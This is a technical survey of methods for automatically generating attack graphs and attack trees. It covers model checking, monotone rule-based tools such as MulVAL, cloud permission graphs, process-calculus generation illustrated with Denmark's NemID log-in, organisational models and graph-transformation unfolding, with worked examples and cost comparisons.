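Each state fully describes the system, so an action can make facts false as well as true. One of Sheyner and Wing's rules describes an attack that gives the intruder full control of a web server but also stops its web service. Any later step that depends on that service is then impossible, so the graph leaves it out.

Sheyner and Wing's definition of an attack model also covers the defender and the system itself, each with its own states and actions. A defender could close a connection or reset a password, and a network link could fail by itself. In the toolkit, however, the defender can only raise an alarm. They leave repairs and countermeasures made during an attack to later work.

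Such countermeasures must be added to the model carefully, because the model checker considers every possible order of events. If the model allows an administrator to reset a stolen password at any time, the graph will still contain the attack in which the thief logs in before the reset. To show that a quick response would help, the modeller must require the reset to happen before the thief's next move. Another option is to treat the attack as a game and check whether the defender has a reply to everything the attacker might do. Sheyner outlines a version of this. More recently, in *A Formal Verification Approach to Handle Attack Graphs*, Catta, Leneutre and colleagues define attack graphs in terms of an attacker and several defenders who interact during an attack, and present a tool for this called AG2IS.

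Model checkers can also test liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. Sheyner and Wing's example is that every cheque deposited at a bank eventually clears. An attacker can violate this without gaining access to anything, by keeping the payment system busy for ever. The algorithm that works back from unsafe states cannot find such attacks, because no single state shows that the cheque will never clear. Sheyner's explicit-state algorithm can find them by looking for loops that the system can repeat endlessly without clearing the cheque.

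On a small network, an administrator can use a model checker to test changes before making them. Sheyner and Wing tried this on a testbed of five hosts and an attacker's machine. The first attack graph had 19 nodes and 20 paths to the host they wanted to protect. After they added a firewall rule that blocked outside traffic to a vulnerable chat program, two paths remained, both through a web server. A second rule, which blocked the web server's access to the chat program, left the graph empty, and the web server could stay online.

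Larger networks are still difficult to model-check. Spreading the search over a computing cluster adds speed and memory, but in the worst case doubling the cluster makes room for only one more yes-or-no variable. The water-treatment testbed had 12 devices, whereas NetSPA analysed simulated networks of about 40,000 hosts. Sheyner and Wing acknowledge that methods that assume monotonicity, meaning an attacker never loses anything once gained, can scale better because their graphs grow only polynomially with the number of facts.

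## Reachability rules for networks and cloud permissions

Under monotonicity, an attacker who has taken over a machine still controls it whatever they do next. A program that makes this assumption does not need to store complete states of the system. It keeps one list of facts that are true or that the attacker can make true, and never removes anything from it:

1. List every fact in the system model, including where the attacker starts.
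2. Find a rule whose preconditions are all on the list, and add its conclusion.
3. Repeat until no rule adds anything new.

The program can apply the rules in any order, because no step can rule out another. This avoids most of a model checker's work. A model checker needed over a million states for the 20 independent hosts, but the list needs only 20 entries.

### Why the cost is polynomial

Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik turned this idea into an algorithm in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (2002). In the worst case, its cost is proportional to

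A² × E

where A is the number of possible facts and E the number of exploits, counting the same exploit separately for each pair of hosts. A simple count gives this bound. Every round of checking the rules, except the last, adds at least one fact, so there are at most about A rounds. Each round tries up to E exploits, and looking up one exploit's preconditions takes at most about A steps.

*A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* (Ou, Boyer and McQueen, 2006) applies this bound to a network of N hosts. An exploit usually involves two hosts, so E grows with N². The facts include which hosts can connect to which, so A also grows with N², and the bound grows with N⁶. Doubling the number of hosts would multiply the bound by 64. Ou and colleagues call this a very conservative estimate, but they could find no measurements on large networks to compare it with. *An Annotated Review of Past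 Papers on Attack Graphs* (Lippmann and Ingols, 2005) reports that Ammann and colleagues expected the method to work for hundreds of hosts at most. The example Ammann and colleagues analysed, by hand, had three hosts.

### MulVAL

MulVAL, the tool whose predictions Sommestad and Sandström tested, was designed for much larger networks. Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005), in *MulVAL*, write both the facts and the rules in Datalog, a simple logic language. In slightly simplified form, one of the rules is

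canConnect(Attacker, H2, Port) :- canRun(Attacker, H1, User), allowed(H1, H2, Port)

The conclusion is to the left of ":-" and the preconditions are to the right. Capitalised names are variables. The rule means that an attacker who can run code on any host H1 can connect to any host H2 that H1 can reach over the network. Under another rule, an attacker can run code on a host if a program there accepts connections on some port, the attacker can connect to that port, and the program has a flaw that gives a remote attacker the program's privileges.

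The rules describe general techniques, so a newly reported flaw usually requires only a new fact. Datalog rules cannot create new names, which limits the number of possible facts. With n names, a statement with three blanks can produce at most n³ facts. MulVAL runs on the XSB logic engine, which stores each result so it never derives the same fact twice.

MulVAL then compares the completed list with a policy that states who may access which data, and treats any access the policy does not allow as a violation. On a real network with seven hundred users, MulVAL found that a flaw in an image-processing library exposed users' files to outsiders, and the administrators patched it. The workstations also had three flaws in the core of their operating system, but an attacker could exploit these only after getting local access. The administrators trusted their local users, so they could leave those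 flaws unpatched and avoid a restart.

That decision was safe only while no new flaw let an outsider in. MulVAL can test this by adding imaginary flaws to the list. With 1,000 hosts and 20 kinds of program, testing an unknown flaw in each kind of program took 12 seconds, and testing flaws in each pair took 273 seconds.

Ou and colleagues measured the basic analysis on artificial networks made up of similar Linux machines:

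| Hosts | Time for the analysis |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 seconds |
| 200 | 0.22 seconds |
| 400 | 0.75 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3.85 seconds |
| 2,000 | 15.8 seconds |

Doubling the network from 1,000 to 2,000 hosts roughly quadrupled the time. Scanning one machine took 236 seconds, but many machines can run their scans at once.

Ou and colleagues' rules covered 84% of the Red Hat Linux flaws in a public database. The rules did not cover flaws that only leak or alter data, because the database did not specify which data an attacker could reach. This is a serious gap when the attacker's goal is to steal a file.

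More detailed rules can also give misleading results. Lippmann and Ingols describe an attack graph from Topological Vulnerability Analysis, a tool that uses the algorithm of Ammann and colleagues, in which an attacker takes over a web server and uses a file-copying program there to download further tools. The analysis therefore lists removing that program as one way to protect the target. But an attacker who controls the server has many other ways to bring in files that no rule covers. Lippmann and Ingols prefer a cruder rule under which anyone who controls a machine can run any tool on it.

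### From a list of facts to a graph

A list of facts shows what an attacker can reach but not how. The original MulVAL could print attack paths one by one, but on a real network of 20 machines there were too many to print. In their 2006 paper, Ou and colleagues changed the program to record every successful use of a rule, with its conclusion and the facts that satisfied its preconditions. A second program then builds a graph from these records:

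1. For each record, create an AND node that represents this use of the rule.
2. Connect the AND node to its conclusion and to each of its preconditions.
3. If a fact already has a node, reuse it.

A fact with several AND nodes beneath it works as an OR. The facts at the bottom come from the system model, for example "the web server accepts connections from the internet". Ou and colleagues say their graph shows why an attack is possible, while a model checker's graph shows how it unfolds. To get an attack tree whose leaves are the attacker's actions, a program has to add an action for each use of a rule.

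The graph's size depends on the rule with the most ways to fill in its variables. In MulVAL this is the connection rule above, which involves two hosts and so has on the order of N² combinations for N hosts. Each use of a rule adds a limited number of nodes and links, so the graph also grows with N². Building it takes time proportional to N² log N, because looking up existing nodes gets slightly slower as the graph grows. These bounds assume a fixed set of rules, and a new rule that combined three hosts could raise the N² in both bounds to N³.

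Ou and colleagues built graphs for simulated networks of up to 1,000 hosts on an ordinary PC. When every host could connect to every other, the time grew somewhat faster than the square of the number of hosts, and the largest graph almost filled the computer's 1 GB of memory. But when all hosts connected only through a central machine, the graph stayed the same size regardless of the number of hosts, because the only route to the target was through that machine.

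Sheyner's model-checking toolkit took about 15 minutes to produce a graph with 10 million edges for a network of 10 hosts with five vulnerabilities each. It ran on an older computer with a quarter of the memory, but its running time also grew exponentially with the number of hosts, which a faster computer would not change.

### Cloud roles and container clusters

The same procedure works for permissions. A generator can take facts such as "role R may read store S" from an analysis of the access policies, then apply rules like these:

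- An attacker who holds role Q also gets role R if Q may switch to R.
- An attacker who controls a machine gets the role that the machine runs with.
- An attacker who controls a container with full access to its machine's files also controls the machine.
- An attacker who controls a machine also controls every container on it.

Together, these rules can find an attack that starts in a container, moves to the machine running it, and uses that machine's cloud role to read a data store. Some open-source tools take a similar approach. NCC Group's Principal Mapper represents the users and roles in an AWS account as a graph, linking one to another if the first can act as the second. Datadog's KubeHound builds a similar graph for Kubernetes, in which the links between containers, machines and identities represent attacks.

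Searching such a graph for a path is enough when each step has one precondition, but reading encrypted data requires two permissions, one for the files and one for the key. If the storage service decrypts the files for the reader, a single role must hold both permissions, and a rule that accepts them from different roles would show a false attack. If the owner encrypted the files before uploading them, the attacker can copy them with one role and decrypt them with another, and a tool that examines roles one at a time would miss this attack. The rules therefore have to specify which role holds each permission and where the files are decrypted.

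The policy analysis has already applied statements that deny access, but an attacker who gains the right to edit a policy can delete them. Lippmann and Ingols make the same criticism of network tools that work out all connections in advance, since these tools cannot model an intruder who takes over a firewall and changes its settings. A monotonic generator can cover such cases, but it needs an extra rule, for example that whoever can edit the policy of store S can also read S.

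### A worked example: stealing model weights

Suppose a company keeps the weights of an AI model, W, in encrypted storage. Obtaining them requires read access to the files, B, and the ability to decrypt them, K. Both come with the role that training jobs use, T. An attacker can get T through step a, such as stealing a credential, or through steps b and c together, such as taking over a scheduling server and making it run a job under T. The rules are:

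- T follows from a.
- T follows from b and c.
- B follows from T.
- K follows from T.
- W follows from B and K.

The program starts with a, b and c on its list, since the attacker can take any of these steps. It adds T, then B and K, then W, and stops when nothing more can be added. Although T goes on the list only once, the program has to record both ways of getting it, or the graph would omit an attack. A model checker that treated all seven letters as separate yes-or-no facts would visit 33 states.

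The resulting graph has eight nodes if B, K and W combine their preconditions directly: one for each letter, plus an AND node that joins b and c. Since B and K both depend on T, the graph has two links to the same node. A tree cannot share a node in this way, so it needs a second copy of T and everything beneath it:

- W: obtain the weights (AND)
  - B: read the files
    - T: get the training role (OR)
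      - a
      - Both of these (AND)
        - b
        - c
  - K: decrypt the files
    - T: get the training role (OR)
      - a
      - Both of these (AND)
        - b
        - c

The tree has 13 nodes. We can find the minimal attacks by working up from the bottom. The attacker can get T with {a} or {b, c}, so the same sets also give B and K. Combining each way of getting B with each way of getting K gives {a}, {a, b, c} and {b, c} for W. The set {a, b, c} contains steps that the attacker doesn't need, so the minimal attacks are {a} and {b, c}.

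The copies can distort calculations. If a costs the attacker $5,000 and b and c cost $2,000 each, the cheapest way to get T costs $4,000. The usual sum counts this under both B and K, giving $8,000 for W, although an attacker who has T already has both permissions. Wideł and colleagues describe two standard interpretations of a tree that handle copies differently. In one, the tree is a true-or-false formula, so repeating a step changes nothing. In the other, an attack is a collection in which the same step can occur several times. The first suits this example, but in other trees two leaves with the same label might mean two separate actions, such as stealing two credentials. A generator should therefore record which leaves are copies.

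### How copying makes trees explode

Now suppose that sharing occurs at several levels. At each level, a fact requires two permissions, and both depend on the same fact one level down. The tree contains the top fact once, the shared fact below it twice, and the next one four times. With n levels, it contains 2ⁿ copies of the bottom subtree.

The bottom subtree has five nodes (T, a, b, c and the AND node). Each level above it adds three nodes to the graph, so a graph with n such levels has 5 + 3n nodes. In the tree, each level doubles the number of nodes and adds three, so the tree has 8 × 2ⁿ − 3 nodes.

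| Levels of sharing | Nodes in the graph | Copies of the bottom subtree | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 13 |
| 2 | 11 | 4 | 29 |
| 10 | 35 | 1,024 | 8,189 |
| 20 | 65 | 1,048,576 | 8,388,605 |

Every row still has only two minimal attacks, {a} and {b, c}. The tree grows because of how the permissions depend on each other.

This undermines one of the main reasons for wanting a tree. *Scalable Security Model Generation and Analysis Using k-importance Measures* (2013) notes that calculations on trees scale well only if the tree stays polynomial in size. One solution is to expand each shared fact once and cross-reference it elsewhere, as Ou and colleagues do when they print their graphs as outlines. The weights example then needs nine lines, and 20 levels of sharing need only 85. Another solution is to allow shared nodes and use calculations designed for them. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg,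 Budde and Stoelinga, in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, count such graphs as attack trees but distinguish them from "proper" trees.

### Cutting cycles

Facts can also depend on each other circularly. An attacker with full control of a workstation can change its files, and one who can change its program files can plant malicious code and gain full control. XSB avoids looping forever on these rules, but both still appear in the graph, so a program that expanded the graph into a tree by following every link would never finish.

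Deleting whichever link closes a loop is risky, because the choice depends on where the program started. Ou and colleagues propose a test for each link. If fact u depends on fact v, the test removes u from the graph and checks whether the attacker can still get v. If not, the link is useless, because the attacker would need u before getting v.

For example, suppose the key in the weights example also unlocks a stored credential for the training role, so that T follows from K. The attacker cannot get K without T, so this new link is useless and the program can remove it. But if the attacker could also get K by bribing an administrator, the link would be part of a real attack and have to stay, leaving a loop between T and K in the graph. Ou and colleagues estimate that testing every link takes time at most quadratic in the size of the graph, but they had not yet implemented the test.

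*Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2020) gives an example of a loop that attackers can enter at two places. For an attacker who enters at one place, one of the links only leads back to a position the attacker already holds. An attacker who enters at the other place first reaches that position through the same link, so removing it would hide a real attack. Monotonicity therefore does not guarantee a graph without cycles, although *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015) says that it does.

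When building a tree, a program can cut the loop separately on each branch by discarding any option that requires a fact already above it on that branch. This loses no minimal attack. An attacker who needed T to get T would already have it at the earlier point and would keep it, so the steps in between would be unnecessary. Copies of the same fact may then have different options below them, since an option that is circular on one branch can be useful on another.

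### Trees from cut sets

Another way to build a tree is to ignore the intermediate facts and start from the minimal attacks. Engineers who analyse fault trees call the equivalent a minimal cut set, meaning a set of failures that together bring down the system, with none to spare. The weights example has two such sets, so its tree needs only five nodes:

- Obtain the weights (OR)
  - a
  - Both of these (AND)
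    - b
    - c

Dawkins and Hale used cut sets in *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Stage Network Attack Analysis* (2004). Their models, called attack chains, can generate attack trees suitable for the usual calculations, according to Kordy and colleagues. According to Lippmann and Ingols, the program first builds a graph of everything the attacker can do, up to a fixed number of exploits in a row. The user then chooses a goal, and the program extracts the paths that reach it and reduces them to a "minimum cut set".

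Lippmann and Ingols define this term differently in two places. The first definition is a set in which removing any single vulnerability blocks the goal, which matches a minimal attack. The second is the smallest collection of paths that is enough to predict correctly whether the attacker can still succeed after the defender removes any one vulnerability. The second definition could leave out real attacks. If three separate vulnerabilities each let the attacker reach the goal, any two of them are enough to predict that fixing one will not help, so the smallest collection omits the third. Lippmann and Ingols add that the paper does not specify the algorithm for this step, and that the only test used an artificial network with four hosts and four vulnerabilities.

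A tree built from cut sets is easy to check but omits useful information. The five-node tree no longer shows that both attacks go through role T, so an analyst could overlook the option of restricting that role. The number of cut sets can also grow exponentially with the number of independent choices. If a goal has 20 requirements and the attacker can meet each in two independent ways, there are 2²⁰ minimal attacks, whereas an ordinary tree needs only 61 nodes. However, copied subtrees become a problem in ordinary trees when goals share requirements.

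### When attackers lose what they have gained

Real attackers can lose access when credentials expire, administrators end sessions, or repeated wrong passwords lock accounts. The effect of ignoring these losses depends on how the rules use them.

If every precondition requires something to be present, ignoring losses cannot hide an attack, though it can add attacks that would fail on the real system. After each step of an attack that works on the real system, the monotone model's list contains everything the attacker has, and perhaps some things they have lost, so the next step is also possible in the model.

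A generated attack tree can omit attacks that depend on something being lost or switched off. For example, an attacker might deliberately lock a colleague's account, then phone the help desk and ask for a new password. A tree generated from a model in which accounts always work would leave this attack out.

| Event | What a simple monotone model assumes | Effect on the tree |
|---|---|---|
| A stolen credential expires during the attack | It works for ever | False attack, unless the attacker can renew it in time |
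| An administrator ends the attacker's session | The session continues | False attack, if a later step needs the session |
| Wrong guesses lock an account | The attacker can keep guessing | False attack, if guessing takes more tries than the limit |
| An exploit crashes a service that another step needs | The service keeps running | False attack, or a real one that works only in a certain order |
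| The attacker locks an account to get its password reset | The account never locks | Hidden attack |
| The attacker's goal is to take a service offline | The service keeps running | Hidden attack |

If step b in the weights example crashes a service that step c requires, the attack works only when c comes first. The rules record that T needs both steps but not their order, so the tree has an AND refinement where it should have a SAND.

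Lippmann and Ingols note that the method of Ammann and colleagues cannot model attacks that only disable a service, and has to ignore the disabling part of attacks that also do something else. *Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* argues that monotone methods cannot represent real-world situations, and proposes rules that change the system's state instead. *Exact Inference Techniques* considers the monotonicity assumption reasonable in most cases. Hidden attacks often have a simple fix, which is to add "the account is locked" as a new fact without deleting "the account works". The two facts contradict each other, but keeping both lets the program find the help-desk attack.

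An analyst who crosses out false attacks can miss real ones. Suppose the credential from step a lasts one hour and copying the weights takes ten hours. A further step, r, lets the attacker renew the credential indefinitely. The real attack is {a, r}, but in the monotone model {a} is sufficient, so {a, r} is not minimal and a generator that keeps only minimal attacks leaves it out. An analyst who knows about the time limit might then delete {a} and conclude that stealing the credential leads nowhere.

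Dawkins and Hale's method can represent losses because it stores what changes at each step along a path, but the graph of all possible paths can become enormous. Building the time limit into the facts takes less computation. The model can have separate facts for "has role T for an hour" and "can keep role T", and require the second for copying the weights. Step a gives only the first fact, while a and r together give both. Every rule is still monotone, and the generator now finds {a, r}.

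## Trees from process descriptions and models of organisations

MulVAL's rules cover hosts, ports and flawed programs, but not a log-in service that accepts either a certificate or a password, or a carer who could take a customer's bank card. Some generators use more general languages that can describe both. These generators don't need a list of known software flaws, but somebody must first write a description of the system.

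### Processes, channels and checks

Vigo, Nielson and Nielson (2014), in *Automated Generation of Attack Trees*, describe a system as a set of processes that run side by side and send messages over named channels. Their notation is a process calculus, a small formal language for communicating programs. Three kinds of action matter for security:

- **Input:** the process waits for a message on a channel. This represents a security check, because the process cannot continue until a message arrives.
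- **Output:** the process sends a message on a channel. Every process waiting on that channel receives it, so one output passes all the pending checks there.
- **Case:** the process tests whether a particular input received anything, and continues differently depending on the answer.

Knowing a channel means being able to pass the checks on it. For a channel that represents an encrypted link, this means having the encryption key, and for one that represents a door, it means having the door key or being able to fool the retinal scanner. An attack is a set of channels that lets the attacker drive the system to a chosen point in one of the processes.

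The main example is NemID, a national log-in system that almost everyone in Denmark used for banking and public services. It has three processes:

- **Applet** waits for a certificate (cert), or for all three of a user ID (id), a password (pwd) and a one-time password (otp). It then sends a message on the channel "login".
- **Mobile** waits for both a user ID and a PIN (pin), then also sends a message on "login".
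- **Login** waits for a message on "login", then grants access.

The target is the point where Login is about to grant access. The model contains no legitimate user, so any way of reaching this point is an attack.

### From processes to implications

A program reads each process from beginning to end and keeps track of a condition, Φ, which describes what an attacker must know to get this far. Φ starts as "true". The program writes down implications as it goes, where A ⇒ B means that an attacker who can satisfy A also gets B:

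| What the program meets | What it writes down | Condition for what follows |
|---|---|---|
| Input on channel c, stored in variable x | Φ and c ⇒ x | Φ and c |
| Output on channel c | Φ ⇒ c | Φ |
| Test of whether x received anything | Nothing about channels | "Φ and x" if it did, "Φ and not x" if it did not |
| Two processes side by side | Everything from both | Φ for each |

The condition joins an input's channels with "or" if the input accepts any of them, and with "and" if it requires all of them. The program also writes down Φ ⇒ l for every action with a label l, so that the analyst can choose any labelled point as the target.

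The output rule links the processes. An attacker who can make Applet send a message on "login" passes the check in Login without knowing that channel directly.

For NemID, let C stand for Applet's first check, "cert or (id and pwd and otp)". Let x with a subscript mean that Applet received that input, and y the same for Mobile. The implications that matter are:

- cert ⇒ x_cert, with a similar implication for every other input
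- C and x_cert ⇒ login
- C and not x_cert and x_id and x_pwd and x_otp ⇒ login
- id and pin and y_id and y_pin ⇒ login
- login ⇒ target

### Searching backwards from the target

A second program starts at the target and replaces it with the condition that implies it, here "login". It then replaces each channel c with "c, or any condition that implies c", and each variable with the condition for receiving that input. For NemID, this produces a formula with four alternatives:

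- login
- or ((cert or (id and pwd and otp)) and cert)
- or ((cert or (id and pwd and otp)) and not cert and id and pwd and otp)
- or (id and pin)

The formula's parse tree, which shows how its parts fit together, is the attack tree. Each "or" becomes an OR node, each "and" an AND node, and each channel a leaf.

Some of this formula is redundant. The second alternative reduces to "cert", because having the certificate already satisfies the bracket in front of it. The third reduces to "not cert and id and pwd and otp" for the same reason. We can then drop "not cert", since an attacker who does have the certificate succeeds anyway. This leaves

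login or (id and pin) or (id and pwd and otp) or cert

Vigo and colleagues' tool displays the longer version, including the leaf "not cert", which does not describe an attacker's action. They left out the conversion to a plain list of alternatives because it can make a formula exponentially longer.

### Why "login" remains a leaf

The other three alternatives are all ways of obtaining "login". The search also keeps "login" itself as a leaf, because an attacker might obtain it in a way that the model does not describe, for example through a bug in the server. An analyst who wants to ignore such routes can give this leaf the highest possible cost.

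The search treats every channel this way. Suppose we wrote the earlier example of stolen model weights as processes, with a channel for each of the training role T, read access B, decryption K and the steps a, b and c. The simplified formula would be

T or a or (b and c) or (B and K)

The rules in the previous section gave only "a or (b and c)". The two extra attacks are a useful reminder that the role or the permissions could leak in some unforeseen way, but they don't specify how.

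### Loops

Like the facts in MulVAL's graphs, channels can depend on each other in a loop. Suppose password a opens a file containing password b, password b opens a file containing password a, and the target requires both. The implications are:

- a ⇒ b
- b ⇒ a
- a and b ⇒ target

Either password is enough to get the other, so the correct formula is "a or b".

The search cuts such loops by keeping a list, for each branch, of the channels it is already expanding. Vigo and colleagues use this example to show why each branch needs its own list. With separate lists, the search expands a into "a or b" and b into "b or a", so the whole formula is "(a or b) and (b or a)", which simplifies to "a or b".

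With one list for the whole search, expanding a still gives "a or b", but by then both channels are on the list. The search therefore leaves b as it is, and the formula becomes "(a or b) and b". This simplifies to "b", which omits the attack that starts with password a. If the search expands b first, it loses the attack that starts with b instead.

### Computing cost and new components

The number of implications grows in proportion to the number of actions in the processes. Their total length grows at most with the square of that number, because later implications repeat the conditions for getting past earlier checks. A process with n inputs in a row produces formulas containing n² + 2n literals (channels, variables and labels), or 10,200 for 100 inputs.

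The backward search can take exponential time in the worst case, partly because it keeps a separate list for each branch, which means expanding the same channel repeatedly. It took about one second on an ordinary laptop for NemID, a very small system. Vigo and colleagues expect their method to scale better than model checkers in many cases, because it never builds the system's states and so avoids a systematic state explosion, but they left a direct comparison to later work.

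Adding a component is simple because the existing implications do not change. If a bank also lets customers log in with a phone number, a new process, Phone, runs alongside the others, and its implications join the existing ones. Phone must use the same name for the "login" channel, or the program will not connect it to the other processes. Because there is now another way to obtain "login", the search for attacks has to run again, and the simplified formula gains "or phone".

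An analyst can also start with a rough model and replace one process with a more detailed version, as long as both versions have the same inputs and outputs. This lets the analyst add detail only where an attack seems likely from the first tree.

### Finding the cheapest attack

In a longer version of the work, Vigo, Nielson and Nielson (2016), in *Discovering, Quantifying, and Displaying Attacks*, give each channel a cost and use an SMT solver to find the cheapest attack. The solver first finds any attack. It then looks for a different one that costs no more, and repeats this until there are none left. For NemID, the cost of a secret is its length in bits divided by the number of bits that one guess reveals on average:

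| Secret | Assumed length | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| User ID | Already known to the attacker | 0 |
| PIN | 14 bits | 1.5 × 10⁴ |
| One-time password | 20 bits | 10⁶ |
| Password | 52 bits | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Certificate | 2,048 bits | 3.4 × 10⁶¹⁶ |

The cheapest attack uses the user ID and the PIN. It costs 15,000, whereas the cheapest route through Applet costs more than 4 × 10¹⁵. Applet was the standard log-in for all services, so the mobile app weakened the whole system.

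These costs are close to the number of possible values of each secret, so they apply to an attacker who can keep guessing. A bank that locks an account after a few wrong PINs would make the mobile route much harder, but the model cannot count attempts. Vigo and colleagues also admit that a cryptographer would find their assumption about guessing the certificate's key utterly unrealistic. When numbers are this doubtful, the analyst can use rough categories instead, such as "needs computing power" and "needs energy". If some categories cannot be compared, the solver may return several attacks, none with a lower cost than another.

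### What the process model cannot express

Vigo and colleagues prove that the tree covers every attack in the model. This means that if an attacker can reach the target, the tree contains an attack that uses only channels this attacker knows. However, some attacks in the tree may need more than the tree shows.

One reason is that the model is monotone, so even a one-time password works for ever. If a bank asked for one password at log-in and a fresh one for each payment, the modeller would have to give them different names, or the tree would treat them as a single secret.

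The translation also ignores the difference between copies of a process. Suppose a payment needs two approvals, and every clerk can approve it once with their own password. The calculus can express this by giving each copy of the clerk process a private channel. But the translation merges these channels into one, so the tree wrongly shows that a single stolen password is enough. Vigo and colleagues give an abstract example of this error in the 2016 paper.

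The processes can test whether a message arrived but not what it contained. If all users share one password channel, any user's password will pass the check for any account. Vigo and colleagues sketch an extension that inspects messages, but they doubt the extra detail is worth the loss of readability. The formula also records which channels an attacker needs but not in what order, so the tree has no SAND nodes.

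### Maps of people, places and policies

Some attacks depend more on where people can go and whom they can deceive than on messages between programs. Ivanova, Probst and colleagues (2015), in *Attack Tree Generation by Policy Invalidation*, represent an organisation as a map whose nodes are places (rooms, doors, computers), people, and the items or information that people and places hold. Access policies state which credentials a person needs for an action, such as a card and a matching PIN to withdraw money. A credential can also be a fact about the person, for example that Alice trusts them.

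The organisation also has global policies, which forbid certain actions everywhere. The generator assumes that an attacker wants to break one of these, so breaking it becomes the root of the tree. In the paper's example, Charlie provides care for Alice, and Charlie's employer forbids employees to withdraw money with a customer's card. The generator proceeds as follows:

1. **Find the possible attackers.** It matches the policy against everyone on the map. Charlie is the only employee and Alice the only customer, so the attacker is Charlie and the card is Alice's.
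2. **Find the places where the forbidden action is possible.** Here this is the cash machine.
3. **Find out what the attacker lacks.** Charlie needs the card and the PIN. Alice has both, and the PIN is also stored on the card.
4. **Create a subgoal for each missing credential.** For an item, this means going to a place or person that has it. For an identity, the generator adds a leaf for deceiving someone, without specifying how.
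5. **Repeat for every place the attacker must reach.** Each possible path becomes an alternative, and each policy along it may require further credentials.

Alice's front door opens only to people she trusts, so getting in becomes a subgoal too. With simpler labels, the main part of the tree looks like this:

- Withdraw money with Alice's card (SAND)
  - Go to the cash machine
  - Get what is needed and withdraw (SAND)
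    - Get the card (SAND)
      - Enter Alice's home (SAND)
        - Go to the door
        - Impersonate somebody Alice trusts
        - Go inside
      - Take the card from Alice
    - Get the PIN (SAND)
      - Enter Alice's home (the same three steps)
      - Obtain the PIN (OR)
        - Extract it from the card
        - Get it from Alice
    - Withdraw the money

Ivanova and colleagues write these nodes as ANDs but intend the children to happen from left to right, so they are SANDs in effect. Read that way, the tree is slightly wrong, because Charlie goes to the cash machine before getting the card, then withdraws the money without going back. In the paper's own description of the attack, Charlie goes to the machine last. The generator records the places an attacker has reached and the things they have collected, and none of the published rules removes anything from that record. Charlie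 therefore still counts as being at the cash machine while inside Alice's home.

The tree also includes the whole visit to Alice's home twice, which distorts cost calculations just as the copies of role T do in the weights example. Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge that duplicated subtrees are common and suggest removing them afterwards.

Ivanova and colleagues state that the trees are sound and complete for the model, but the paper contains no proof. Completeness also depends on the chosen policy. Alice's computer and online banking password are on the map, and Charlie could use them to transfer money. This attack is missing from the tree because the policy only forbids using her card. A policy against taking customers' money by any means would cover it, but the generator would then have to track where money came from. Ivanova and colleagues only outline how to do this.

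The map's level of detail also limits the detail of the tree. The leaf "extract it from the card" does not explain how to do this, and if the map described what happens inside the cash machine, the generator could find that the PIN is also obtainable there. The map records trust only as present or absent, so the model cannot express that a tired employee is easier to deceive, or that a trick works only on the first attempt. The trees contain no likelihoods either. Impersonation appears as a step because nothing on the map makes Charlie someone Alice trusts, although a real carer would probably ring the bell instead.

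*Transforming graphical system models to graphical attack models* (Ivanova, Probst and colleagues, 2016) starts from an item instead of a policy, and produces a tree of the attacks by which anyone in the system model could obtain that item. This seems to suit an asset such as a file of model weights better, because the analyst does not have to guess who would steal it or which rule they would break. However, in slides with the same title, Probst (2015) acknowledges that success still depends on the modeller's experience and imagination.

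### When an attacker can be in only one place

Huistra (2016) reports in *Automated Generation of Attack Trees by Unfolding Graph Transformation Systems* that Vigo and colleagues privately confirmed that their method can show too many attacks, because it assumes an attacker never loses a channel. Huistra argues that this kind of assumption is especially unnatural for physical security, where it lets an attacker be in several rooms at once.

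Huistra's method uses a graph transformation system, which consists of a graph and a set of rules for changing it. The graph's nodes are things such as people, rooms and keys, and its edges are relations such as "the attacker is in room 1". A rule specifies which edges must exist, which it removes and which it adds. Moving from room 1 to room 2, for example, removes "the attacker is in room 1" and adds "the attacker is in room 2".

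Huistra "glues" each rule to the graph, adding the new edges without removing the old ones, because applying the rules in every possible order would lead to state explosion. The program tags each new edge with the step that created it. It repeats this until it finds no new steps, and the result is called an unfolding. The program can then follow the tags back from any edge to find its history, the steps that must have happened before the edge could exist.

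Gluing alone would have the same fault as the other methods, so the program checks every new step for conflicts between the histories of the edges it needs:

- If two steps only read the same edge, there is no conflict.
- If two steps both remove the same edge, they cannot belong to the same attack.
- If one step reads an edge and another removes it, the reading step must come first. Several such requirements can contradict each other, and then the attack is impossible.

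In one of Huistra's examples, the attacker starts in room 1 and wants to enter room 4, which requires a key from room 2. Each of the other three rooms has a door into room 4, and all the doors are one-way. Without the check, the program finds three ways in, because it treats the attacker as being in rooms 1, 2 and 3 while holding the key. With the check, it finds only the door from room 2, because getting the key meant leaving room 1 and not going to room 3.

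The unfolding also records which steps depend on which, so it can supply the order that the trees of Vigo and colleagues lack. Suppose a data centre lies behind a front door and an inner door with a card reader. If the attacker breaks the front door and uses a stolen card on the inner one, the tree is:

- Reach the data centre (SAND)
  - Prepare (AND)
    - Get the card
    - Break the front door
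  - Use the card on the inner door

The attacker can get the card before or after breaking the front door, and the AND covers both orders. Ten independent steps can happen in many orders, but the unfolding needs only ten entries.

### How well unfolding works

Huistra compared unfolding with building the full graph of states, on two families of small models. One covers only computer networks, while the other adds physical locations:

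| Model | Nodes | Attacks | Full state graph | Unfolding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital only | 8 | 10 | 0.18 seconds | 0.14 seconds |
| Digital only | 23 | 92 | 267 seconds | 0.39 seconds |
| Digital only | 40 | 1,084 | Too slow to measure | 3.3 seconds |
| Digital and physical | 9 | 3 | 0.18 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| Digital and physical | 23 | 20 | 46 seconds | 0.20 seconds |
| Digital and physical | 43 | 370 | Too slow to measure | 18.4 seconds |

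Most of this large difference comes from listing the attacks after the state graph is complete. For the digital model with 23 nodes, the state graph took 3.4 seconds to build, and Huistra's program then spent 264 seconds searching it for attacks. A better search might narrow the gap, but building the unfolding took 0.32 seconds, about a tenth of the time needed to build the state graph.

The last row also shows that unfolding has its own exponential growth. The program stores each edge with its history, so it keeps a separate copy for every way of creating that edge. If the attacker can either break or unlock each of two doors, there are four copies of "the attacker is in the data centre", and with ten doors in a row there would be 1,024. A monotone list of facts would contain this fact only once. Huistra attributes the slow result for the largest model to the number of histories the program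 had to check.

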